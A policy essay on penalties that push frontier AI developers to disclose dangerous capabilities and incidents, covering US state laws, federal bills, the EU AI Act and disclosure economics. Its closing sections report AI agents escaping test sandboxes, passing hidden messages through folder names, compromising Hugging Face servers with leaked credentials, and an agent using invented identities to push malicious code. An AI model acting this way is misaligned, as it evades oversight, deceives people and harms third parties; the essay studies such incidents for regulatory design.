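# Designing penalties that make AI developers disclose rather than conceal inconvenient facts

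## What AI developers must disclose, and three ways to penalize silence

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require these companies to tell the public or a government agency what risks their models carry, and to report some of the things that go wrong. Under this approach, which lawyers call mandatory disclosure, the state leaves most decisions to the company but requires it to provide information that officials and customers can act on. Many companies comply out of habit or conscience. For the others, much depends on how the penalty for keeping quiet compares with what they would lose by speaking up, which for an AI developer can be a great deal.

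Suppose a company's testers find, a month before launch, that a new model can walk an amateur through a step in making a biological weapon. Nobody outside the company has the model, the test logs or the staff who can interpret them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how California should run its new law, notes that companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. If the company reports the finding, it may have to delay the launch, explain itself to customers and have the finding used against it in a lawsuit. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2026, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the model if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. If the company says nothing, the launch goes ahead, and quite possibly nothing bad happens.

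Officials have few ways to counter this. An agency that receives no reports cannot easily tell whether the industry is safe or silent. In the summer of 2026, according to the legal research institute LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks of one another. In one, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A break-in like that has a victim who may notice it, but an alarming test result does not. The Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran complained in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the United States has had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong. Even California, which began collecting incident reports in January 2026, does not have to publish its first anonymized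 summary until 2027.

### False statements, half-truths and silence

Suppose the model in the example gave dangerous help in four of twenty trials. A company that publishes "no dangerous help in any trial" has made a false statement. A company that describes the sixteen safe trials and leaves out the other four has told a half-truth, because each sentence is accurate but the omission misleads the reader. A company that publishes nothing about the trials has kept silent.

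The law is much harder on the first two companies than on the silent one. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that a company that owned terminals for storing heavy fuel oil had not told them how badly a coming international limit on sulfur might hurt the business. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that the anti-fraud rule they relied on, Rule 10b-5(b), covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Justice Sotomayor gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake. He tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, and makes a pure omission if he doesn't mention it. The securities regulator can still act against a company that leaves out something the regulator's rules require. So silence is punishable only if a rule creates a duty to speak, and lawmakers must decide what developers have to report before they can write a sensible penalty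 for not reporting it.

Such a duty normally covers material facts, which are facts that could change the decision of the person entitled to them. An omission is strategic when the developer leaves out a material fact because it expects to do better by staying silent than by disclosing. Penalties mainly deter strategic omissions. A bigger fine does little to prevent accidental ones, such as when an engineer forgets to forward an email.

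The AI laws cover half-truths unevenly. California's SB 53 bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid a developer to knowingly make an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression", but only in the transparency report that it publishes with a new model. That clause does not cover the confidential incident reports that developers would send to the Commerce Department. Prosecutors might still charge a developer that wrote a carefully misleading incident report under the general federal statute on lying to agencies, but they would have to prove that it deceived the agency knowingly and willfully. The gap may be an oversight and would be easy to close.

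A company can also create a half-truth across documents when it promises one thing in public and tells officials another. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised AI companies to guard against this after the November elections by checking their voluntary commitments against what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

The facts at issue also fall into two kinds, dangerous capabilities and incidents. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to grave harm, such as breaking into computer systems. An incident is an event, such as a thief copying the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run the model) or an agent escaping its test environment. An incident has a date, usually a log and sometimes an outside witness, so an investigator who hears of it later can often work out when the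 company knew. Evidence of a capability comes from tests, and the results depend on how hard the testers tried, so two honest teams may disagree about whether a model has it. A capability is therefore easier to hide than an incident, and it is harder to prove that a company hid it.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a reporting system that would cover both confirmed harms and situations likely to cause harm, including dangerous capabilities. It uses two OECD terms, "AI incident" and "AI hazard". The statutes use a narrower term, "critical safety incident", but their definitions differ. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that in California a loss of control counts only if it results in injury or major property damage. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four triggers in the FRONTIER Act require no harm. Moran's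 bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is broader still and makes capabilities and near misses reportable in their own right.

### Forfeiture, fines and safe harbors

Lawmakers have three main ways to penalize silence or make disclosure less burdensome. One is all-or-nothing forfeiture, which takes away a whole right for one serious failure to disclose. For example, a life insurer that discovers a customer hid a heart condition when applying can cancel the entire policy in its early years, even if every other answer on the form was true.

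A proportional fine rises with the harm, the gain, the offender's revenue or the length of the violation. For example, the US penalty for filing a tax return late grows with the unpaid tax and with each month of delay, up to a maximum.

A safe harbor reduces or removes liability for people who meet stated conditions. For example, a landlord might promise not to charge tenants for water damage if they report the leak within a day. The promise has little value to a tenant who knows that the landlord never inspects or charges anyone, so a safe harbor usually needs to be backed by a fine or a forfeiture. Most real systems combine them.

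All of these designs depend on separating two penalties that people tend to treat as one. A driver who scrapes a parked car owes the owner for the damage, and a driver who then leaves without a note commits a second offense. The scrape is the underlying violation, the wrong or failure that a report would reveal. The extra punishment for leaving is the concealment penalty. If drivers who leave and are later identified pay only what they would have paid by staying, leaving is the better bet, because there may be no witness. Raising the charge for the scrape makes leaving more tempting.

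AI law is unusual in that the fact to be disclosed is often not a violation. A California developer whose model turns out to be very good at hacking has not broken SB 53 by building it. The developer breaks the law by failing to publish or report what the statute requires or, if it is large, by departing from its own published safety rules. It mostly fears that disclosure will bring delay, lost business and lawsuits under other laws, and legislators writing a disclosure statute control only some of those consequences. The AI Incident Reporting Act would at least separate the penalty for failing to report, a fine from the Commerce Department, from liability for the incident itself. The bill would largely keep the report out of court, but the developer could still be held liable if someone proved the case with information obtained independently.

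### Who owes what to whom in December 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first and served as the model for the other states. It has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. The law covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, these developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework describing how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only in-house. The state attorney general can sue violators.

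New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, so comparisons written before then describe a different law. The resulting law differs from California's in "minor but meaningful ways" (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*). It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

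Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. No other American jurisdiction requires this, according to Dunne (2026) in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Dunne interprets the Illinois, New York and California laws as intentionally coordinated. Illinois bills passed in the spring session normally take effect the following January 1. On that schedule, SB 315 would take effect on the same day as New York's law, and only California's would be in force now. John Bailey's October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute compares all three laws.

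These laws are modest. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026, the think tank CSIS found that the most ambitious state proposals failed while measures that mirror industry practice passed. A company that was already publishing safety frameworks and test results therefore has little new paperwork to do, but it can no longer stop publishing when the news is bad.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models. Since August 2, 2025, it has required companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to keep technical documentation for regulators. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California threshold. The Commission has been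 able to fine these companies since August 2, 2026, though models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on the risks of each model in the most powerful group. Much of this information goes only to officials, so companies can be franker, but outsiders are less likely to catch a company that conceals something.

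Federal disclosure rules exist only as bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. An AI system had just broken out of its developer's test environment, and one of those colleagues, Erin Houchin, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the draft's frontier provisions closely track the three state laws.

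The FRONTIER Act's duties grow with the size of the company. Every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. A large developer, one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a framework, undergo a yearly audit, register, and report confidentially on the risks of models it uses internally. The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed outside body to assess them continuously. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on these subjects, and the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the state laws it targets.

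Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is narrower. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which developers and models it covers, and those developers would report to the Secretary.

Neither bill has come close to passing. In July, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) showed the AI Incident Reporting Act still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The article mentions a measure with transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit duties. That description fits the FRONTIER Act, so the bill may have won a committee vote that LegiScan had not recorded.

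Both bills will lapse unless they become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The next Congress may be more receptive to them. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged strong AI legislation much more likely after the Democrats' midterm victory. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to persist but thinks a federal standard is possible.

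### Why patents, drugs, securities and taxes are useful comparisons

The oldest of the American AI laws has been in force for less than a year, so there is hardly any record of how developers respond to its penalties. Four older fields have long records. A patent applicant must tell the patent office about earlier inventions it knows of that might defeat its claim. A drug company must report serious injuries among patients who take its products. A publicly traded company must tell investors about losses and major lawsuits, and a taxpayer must declare income. Much like an AI developer, each of them has to hand over damaging facts, which often nobody else knows, to someone who may act on them against its interests.

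The older fields are also useful because lawmakers and courts have tried very different penalties there. If a court finds that a patent applicant deliberately deceived the patent office, it can refuse to enforce the whole patent. Drug and securities regulators rely heavily on fines and settlements. Tax authorities often penalize people less if they come forward before an audit begins.

One obvious limit of the comparison is the number of cases. The US Internal Revenue Service handles more than 150 million individual returns a year and audits a random sample of them to estimate how much income goes undeclared, so it has at least a rough idea of how often concealment succeeds. Only a small group of companies train frontier models, too few for a regulator to draw a useful random sample. With so few cases, lawyers for AI developers also have to guess what happens to clients who confess, which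 tax lawyers know from experience. A developer that can't predict the reward for confessing has one more reason to hold off.

One advantage of having so few large developers is that outsiders can inspect them all. The FRONTIER Act would give outside assessors access to the unredacted records of each of the largest developers, and no tax authority has the resources to do that for every taxpayer.

Harm is also harder to measure for AI. An accountant can compute the tax owed on undeclared income. When a hidden loss is revealed, the fall in the share price roughly measures the harm. Even for drugs, where causation is difficult to establish, researchers can compare patients who took the product with patients who did not. A near miss at an AI laboratory has injured nobody. The disaster it warned of might have been enormous (the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than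 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage), but experts could disagree widely about how likely it was. There is therefore no estimate of harm that both sides would accept as the basis for a proportionate fine.

The state also has less to take away from AI developers. Governments grant patents and permission to sell drugs, but SB 53 gives developers nothing that California could revoke. The FRONTIER Act would come closer to creating a revocable permission, because a large developer would need a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. However, that statement mainly covers the company's ownership and contact details, and contains nothing about what its models can do.

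## Calculating when silence pays

Lawmakers who want AI developers to report bad news have no patent or license to take away, so they have to rely mainly on fines. The fine they need depends on how much a developer loses by reporting and how often concealment is discovered. Train fares work the same way. If a ticket costs $3 and inspectors check one trip in twenty, a passenger who never buys one saves $60 over twenty trips and pays one penalty fare on average. The penalty has to be more than $60 to make buying tickets cheaper.

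The same arithmetic applies to a developer that cares only about money and has just learned something bad about its model.

### The costs of reporting and of silence

Reporting has a business cost, D, which includes the delay to a launch, lost sales and any help the report gives to rivals. If the report reveals an underlying violation, the company also pays a penalty for it, s, which may be reduced because the company came forward. The total cost of reporting is therefore D + s.

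A company that stays silent pays only if someone discovers the concealment and acts on it, which happens with detection probability p. It then pays the ordinary penalty for the underlying violation, S, plus the concealment penalty, F. On average, silence costs p(S + F).

Reporting is at least as cheap as silence when D + s is no more than p(S + F). Solving for the concealment penalty gives:

F ≥ (D + s)/p − S

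Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue finds a dangerous capability in testing shortly before a launch. Reporting it would cost about 1% of one month's revenue, or $42 million, and the chance of detection is 0.2. Having a capable model is not a violation, so s and S are both zero. The fine F must then be at least $42 million divided by 0.2, or $210 million, which is about a day and a half of the company's revenue. If the fine were only $100 million, silence would cost the company $20 million on average, $22 million less than reporting.

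Both inputs are guesses, and the answer changes a lot with them. The table shows the smallest sufficient fine for the same company.

| Cost of reporting (D) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $42 million (1% of a month's revenue) | $84 million | $210 million | $840 million | $4.2 billion |
| $420 million (10%) | $840 million | $2.1 billion | $8.4 billion | $42 billion |
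| $4.2 billion (a full month) | $8.4 billion | $21 billion | $84 billion | $420 billion |

Doubling D has the same effect as halving p. In practice D may vary more, because one finding might require a few days of extra testing and another might delay the company's main product by a month. The detection probability matters most when it is low. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 adds only $21 million to the $84 million fine in the top row, while a fall from 0.1 to 0.05 adds $420 million. In the bottom right of the table, the fine exceeds the company's annual revenue and no court could collect it, so the state has to make detection more likely or reporting cheaper.

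The p in the formula is the developer's estimate of the chance of being caught. If officials believe they would catch one concealment in five and the developer thinks they would catch one in twenty, a $210 million fine based on the officials' estimate is a quarter of what is needed to deter the developer.

An underlying violation raises the required fine further. Suppose the developer has also broken its own published safety rules, and the penalty for that is $100 million whether it confesses or is caught. F must then be at least $610 million. Each dollar of ordinary penalty adds four dollars to the required concealment penalty, because a company that reports is certain to pay the ordinary penalty and a company that hides pays it one time in five. Waiving the $100 million for companies that report themselves would lower the minimum F to $110 million.

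These figures leave out some complications, which can lower or raise the fine needed. A company whose secret comes out may suffer the delay and lost sales anyway. If it always did, the fine in the original example could fall to $168 million. But investigations are slow. If the company expects to pay five years later and discounts future costs at 10% a year, the fine would have to be about $338 million.

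### Why silence does not give a company away

Fines might be unnecessary if customers took a developer's silence as a sign of bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

Suppose ten developers have run the same safety test, which gives scores from 1 (dangerous) to 10 (safe), and each got a different score. Customers know that every developer has a score, and they pay more for safer models. A developer can publish its true score or publish nothing. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each model is average, a 5.5. The developers with 6 or more are above that average, so they publish. Customers then realize that the silent developers have scores between 1 and 5, and assume a 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish. The average of the rest falls to 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes, followed by the one with a 2.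 Only the developer with a 1 is still silent, and customers can infer its score.

Economists call this unraveling. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) treats it as the start of research on voluntary disclosure. Much of the later research explains why so much bad news stays hidden anyway.

Ronald Dye gave one explanation in 1985: the audience often can't tell whether a company has any news. If each developer in the example had only an even chance of having run the test, a silent developer might have nothing to publish, so customers couldn't assume the worst. They would estimate its score at about 4.6, and developers with scores of 1 to 4 would stay silent and pass for untested. If nine developers in ten had run the test, only those with a 1 or a 2 could hide this way. Frontier AI is closer to the even-chance case, because outsiders rarely know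 which tests a company ran last month or whether an agent got loose during one.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the cost of disclosure has a similar effect. If everyone has a score, as in the earlier case, but publishing it hurts a developer as much as losing two points of safety, developers with scores of 1 to 4 stay silent. If it hurts as much as losing three points, those with scores of 5 and 6 stay silent too. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, describes this result and Verrecchia's later finding that companies withhold more when their information is less precise. That is discouraging for AI because capability tests are so imprecise. In lecture slides on the 1983 model, Zhu adds that the competitive cost of disclosure may fall over time, which could explain why some news comes out late.

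People can also be too trusting even when silence is easy to interpret. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game. One player knew a number and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other had to guess it, and the first player earned more when the guess was high. Under unraveling, nearly everyone should reveal the number, but players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many guessers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses, and the players who withheld numbers had predicted this fairly accurately. A VoxEU column on the research recommended that policymakers help customers understand what silence means. Customers of AI developers get little of this feedback, since they seldom learn afterwards what a silent company knew.

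### Evidence from hidden cyberattacks

Cyberattacks allow a test outside the laboratory, because a company often knows about an attack well before its investors do. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, examined 276 attacks on 156 publicly traded US companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases the company disclosed the attack before or as outsiders discovered it. In 47 cases the company knew about the attack for at least two days but said nothing until an outsider revealed it. Target, for example, confirmed the theft of data from 40 million payment cards about three weeks after the breach, when others had already discovered it. In the other 86 cases an outsider revealed the attack and the company dismissed it as immaterial or ignored the reports.

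The researchers then compared each company's share price with the wider market. When companies disclosed an attack themselves, their shares fell an average of 0.33% over about three trading days and 0.72% over about thirty, both too small to distinguish from chance. When companies had withheld the attack, their shares fell 1.47% and 3.56% over the same periods. For a company worth $27 billion, the average size in this group, a 3.56% fall is about $960 million.

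The most likely explanation is that companies disclosed the mild attacks and hid the serious ones, as Dye's 1985 theory predicts. Other measures of damage support this, though less strongly. Hidden attacks averaged 4.92 on a ten-point severity index, and disclosed ones averaged 4.32. Companies' estimates of their losses were about three times as high for hidden attacks, but only 32 companies across both groups gave an estimate.

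Amir and colleagues also used the theory to estimate how suspicious investors have to be before a company discloses an attack. Suspicion alone pushes down the share price, so at some point a company has less to lose by admitting a modest attack. From the two monthly price falls, they calculated that companies disclose when investors see about a 40% chance that they are hiding an attack. This figure is rough. Without an assumption about how losses are distributed, the same price falls imply only that the chance is at least 20%, and using companies' own loss estimates gives 69%. The figure also measures investors' suspicion before anything has come out, so it can't serve as the detection probability in the formula.

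The larger price falls don't show that the market punishes concealment, because the hidden attacks were worse to begin with. When the researchers used differences in state law to separate the effect of withholding from that of severity, they found no clear price penalty for withholding itself. A market penalty would reduce the fine that the state has to impose, but lawmakers shouldn't count on investors to provide F.

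There is weak evidence that a legal duty to report breaches makes companies less likely to withhold them. About half of the states required companies to notify the state attorney general of certain breaches. Companies incorporated in those states withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19.0% for companies incorporated elsewhere. The first group had only 51 attacks, so a few different decisions would have changed the result.

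The effect of lawsuits is harder to determine. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), a summary of the work on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that companies call attacks immaterial when they are really staying silent for fear of litigation, which follows disclosure almost automatically. Yet high-tech companies, which generally face more lawsuits, made up 22% of the disclosing group and 9% of the withholding group. Both findings could be right, because lawsuits raise the cost of both reporting and getting caught, and the balance can differ from one company to another. High-tech companies may also be better at noticing and fixing attacks.

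The formula treats a company as a single decision-maker, but the managers who choose silence may have their own reasons. Companies whose top executives had above-median holdings of shares and options withheld 33% of attacks, compared with 23% at other companies. In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that insiders traded on attacks their companies were withholding, but did so less where state law clearly required a report. A fine the company pays years later may do little to deter an executive who can sell shares before the news comes out.

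These figures omit attacks that nobody ever revealed. Public companies disclosed about 300 attacks in the period, while the telecommunications company Verizon counted more than 20,000 breaches across the US private sector. Many of those breaches involved private companies or did little damage, so the gap does not measure concealment, but the 47 known cases are probably a small share of all concealed attacks.

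### When damages go to the buyers

So far we have assumed that the state collects the penalty for concealment. If the penalty instead goes to the people the company misled, as in a shareholder lawsuit, increasing it can lead to less disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) shows this in a model of someone selling an asset.

Suppose buyers would pay $100 for an asset if they heard nothing and $80 if the seller admitted a defect. A seller who hides the defect overcharges by $20. An investigator uncovers this one time in five, and a court then orders the seller to pay the buyer twice the overcharge, or $40. The expected damages are $8, so hiding the defect still pays. Buyers also know they may receive compensation, so they will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. If the court raises damages to three times the overcharge, buyers will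 pay even more, so silence becomes more profitable and more sellers choose it. A higher chance of detection has the same effect, because it makes compensation more likely.

The algebra shows how far the result extends. Let N be the price when the seller is silent, V the price after disclosure and m the multiple of the overcharge that the court awards. The seller stays silent if N − pm(N − V) is greater than V, which simplifies to:

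(1 − pm)(N − V) > 0

As long as pm is less than 1, the damages drop out of the decision, and the seller compares only the two prices. With p at 0.2, the multiple would have to exceed five before the damages deterred anyone. This matches the earlier formula, which also requires a penalty of at least the gain from silence divided by p. Dye's result therefore applies to damages that are too small to deter concealment. A fine of the same size paid to the state would not deter the seller either, but it would not raise the price that buyers offer a silent seller.

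Damages work better in other models. *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) discusses work by Schantl and Wagenhofer, who call Dye's mechanism a pure-insurance effect. When Schantl and Wagenhofer added a reputational loss for managers who withhold news, managers began to disclose the very worst news, and higher damages did not necessarily reduce disclosure. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's own model has no reputational loss. In it, a company receives private news at random times between its compulsory reports and can disclose it fully or selectively. Raising damages within a middle range makes the company switch from selective to full disclosure.

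The models differ mainly in what the company stands to lose and how freely it can change its strategy over time. The data that Gietzmann and Ostaszewski review tend to support the more favorable models. Field, Lowry and Shu found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits were more likely to warn investors about poor earnings, and they found some evidence that early warnings made lawsuits less likely. An AI law can avoid much of the problem by making developers pay the concealment penalty to the state, separately from any compensation for victims.

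An effective penalty also changes how people interpret silence. In the model in *No news is good news* (2016), the threat of lawsuits leads companies to disclose bad news early, so investors start to treat silence as a good sign. Even companies with good news then stay quiet, because investors already infer it from their silence. A company that still hides bad news benefits from that trust, so it has more to lose by reporting than it did before the penalty existed.

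### When a warning helps a rival

D also includes the help that a report gives competitors. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began a project to help defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing", but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such flaws.

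*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this episode to introduce a model of two AI laboratories. The first laboratory tests its system and may find verifiable evidence of danger. It also knows whether it has reached an important research milestone. It can publish a warning that proves the danger but reveals nothing else, and defenders can then take precautions. The second laboratory sees the warning and decides whether to keep to its schedule or rush its next project. Rushing makes an accident more likely, and an accident would hurt both laboratories.

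A warning gives the rival a reason to slow down, because rushing is more dangerous than the rival thought, but also a reason to hurry, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. In Ding's example, 70% of laboratories with a dangerous finding have reached the milestone, compared with 10% of the others. Rushing is worthwhile for the rival if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the first laboratory has reached the milestone.

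An advanced laboratory has a lead to protect and loses three times as much as a less advanced one when the rival rushes, so it stays silent more often. This limits how often the rival rushes. If the rival rushed after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that most warnings would come from less advanced ones, and rushing would not be worth the money. If it never rushed, advanced laboratories would warn freely, and rushing would be worth the money again. Unless the reward for warning is very high, the rival therefore rushes after some warnings, just often enough to keep the share of warnings from advanced laboratories at 60%.

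Ding then adds a subsidy for warnings, which could be a payment, good publicity or a safe harbor. The table gives results for four subsidy sizes, in the model's arbitrary units. Without warnings, the chance of an accident in the example is 3.6%.

| | No subsidy | Subsidy of 1.725 | Subsidy of 3.25 | Subsidy of 6.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that publish a dangerous finding | 3.4% | 11.3% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
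| Chance that the rival rushes after a warning | 11.4% | 37.5% | 60.6% | 100% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.020 | −0.039 | −0.024 | +0.077 |

Larger subsidies produce more warnings, but each warning is more likely to set off a race. A subsidy of 1.725 makes accidents least likely, and the largest subsidy does more harm than having no warnings. An official who looked only at the number and accuracy of warnings would think the largest subsidy had worked best.

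Without a subsidy, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model. The laboratory gains from warning only by protecting itself from an accident, so it warns only when the precautions reduce the danger more than a rushing rival increases it. But it ignores harm to others, so it will warn too rarely if its own share of the harm is small, which is the argument for a modest subsidy.

A confidential channel improves the results much more. In Ding's model, laboratories can report to defenders without the rival seeing, though these reports are assumed to reach fewer defenders and prevent fewer accidents than public warnings do. With a subsidy of 3.25 for either kind of report, the chance that the rival rushes after a public warning falls from 60.6% to 8.3%, and accident risk falls more than six times as much as with public warnings alone. About a third of the advanced laboratories that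 report use the confidential channel.

Ding's model has no fines, but a concealment penalty would make reporting more attractive relative to silence, as a subsidy would. A penalty high enough to make every laboratory publish its dangerous findings would remove the rival's doubt about who is staying silent. The rival would know that 70% of warnings came from advanced laboratories, and it would always rush. On Ding's numbers, the chance of an accident would rise by 0.2 percentage points. If the law instead required every laboratory to report confidentially, the chance would fall by 0.4 points, even with the weaker precautions.

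These numbers are illustrations, and we have little evidence yet of how strongly rivals react to real warnings. OpenAI expanded a cybersecurity access program shortly after Anthropic's announcement, but the program had been running since February, and Ding notes that we can't tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Competitors do sometimes respond to news of progress. OpenAI has reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. The prediction would reverse if the first laboratory were so far ahead that the rival had no hope of catching up, because news of its progress would then discourage the rival.

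The model gives lawmakers a reason to attach their heaviest penalties to reports that only officials and defenders see, such as the incident reports in the FRONTIER Act. It also suggests that a single fine may be too small for the developers whose findings matter most. If publishing its finding cost the $50 billion developer another $100 million in sales to a faster rival, D would rise to $142 million, and the smallest sufficient fine would rise from $210 million to $710 million. A confidential report that didn't leak would keep the smallest sufficient fine at $210 million.

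## Defining the facts that must be reported

A fine for concealment applies only to facts that the law requires a developer to report. If a restaurant must report food poisoning only when a customer goes to the hospital, it can lawfully say nothing about a freezer that failed overnight. F in the formula is then zero for the freezer failure, even if the fine for concealing a hospital case is a million dollars.

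Drafters of a reporting rule have to decide whether harm must have happened before a report is required, whether developers must report dangerous capabilities as well as events, and whether to define reportable facts by a fixed list or a general test. They also have to set a deadline and say what starts it. The American and European rules for frontier developers differ on most of these choices.

### What counts as an incident

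California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorized access to a model's weights, a catastrophe, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Unauthorized access and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured, unless the damage is large enough to be a catastrophe. Deception counts even if no one is hurt, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

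The European rules also mainly cover harm. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property, and requires a report without undue delay. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The code covers more than SB 53 does because a breach counts even if it injures nobody.

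The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps California's four categories but does not require that stolen weights or loss of control cause injury. Developers would have 72 hours to report to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill does not define "loss of control". The term could be read narrowly, to cover only a developer's inability to shut a model down, or broadly, to cover anything an agent does on the internet that nobody authorized.

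The AI Incident Reporting Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, has a longer list and a seven-day deadline. It covers models that try to evade oversight or resist shutdown, attempted thefts of weights that had a credible chance of success, and capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also covers near misses, which it defines as serious incidents that were avoided only because of something other than the developer's safeguards, such as luck or a third party's conduct.

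*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes a case that could fit this definition. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, an agent invented several identities to persuade a maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. If the code could have done serious damage, the bill would require a report, because the developer's precautions played no part in the refusal. SB 53 would not require a report.

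Capabilities are harder to fit into an incident rule because they have no clear date. A team that gets dangerous help from a model in four of twenty trials can always run another twenty before it "reasonably believes" the model has the capability. Frontier models are also now so good at hacking that most new flagship models would probably meet the bill's description, so developers would have to report nearly every launch.

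SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act instead cover capabilities mostly through scheduled reports, namely the transparency reports at release and large developers' summaries of internal risks, which are normally due every three months. A schedule works well for evidence that builds slowly, but a developer that finds something alarming the day after sending its summary may have three months before the next one is due.

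### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, AI agents had to break into software and retrieve hidden codes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct access to the internet. But they could install software from an internal service called Artifactory, which had an internet connection.

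Agents in training runs had been exploiting that connection since May. They left files in Artifactory for one another to read and used it to send requests to outside websites. On July 4 their activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests. By July 8 agents had found another route to the internet and a new way to communicate, by writing messages in folder names.

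On July 10 an agent found and shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. Over the next two days, agents combined this access with previously unknown software flaws and gained administrator-level control of several clusters of Hugging Face servers. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite figures from the AI evaluation group METR that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Most of the agents already had the hidden codes, but their reasoning logs show that they expected the test to also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

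Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible. A security alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on July 19, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on July 21.

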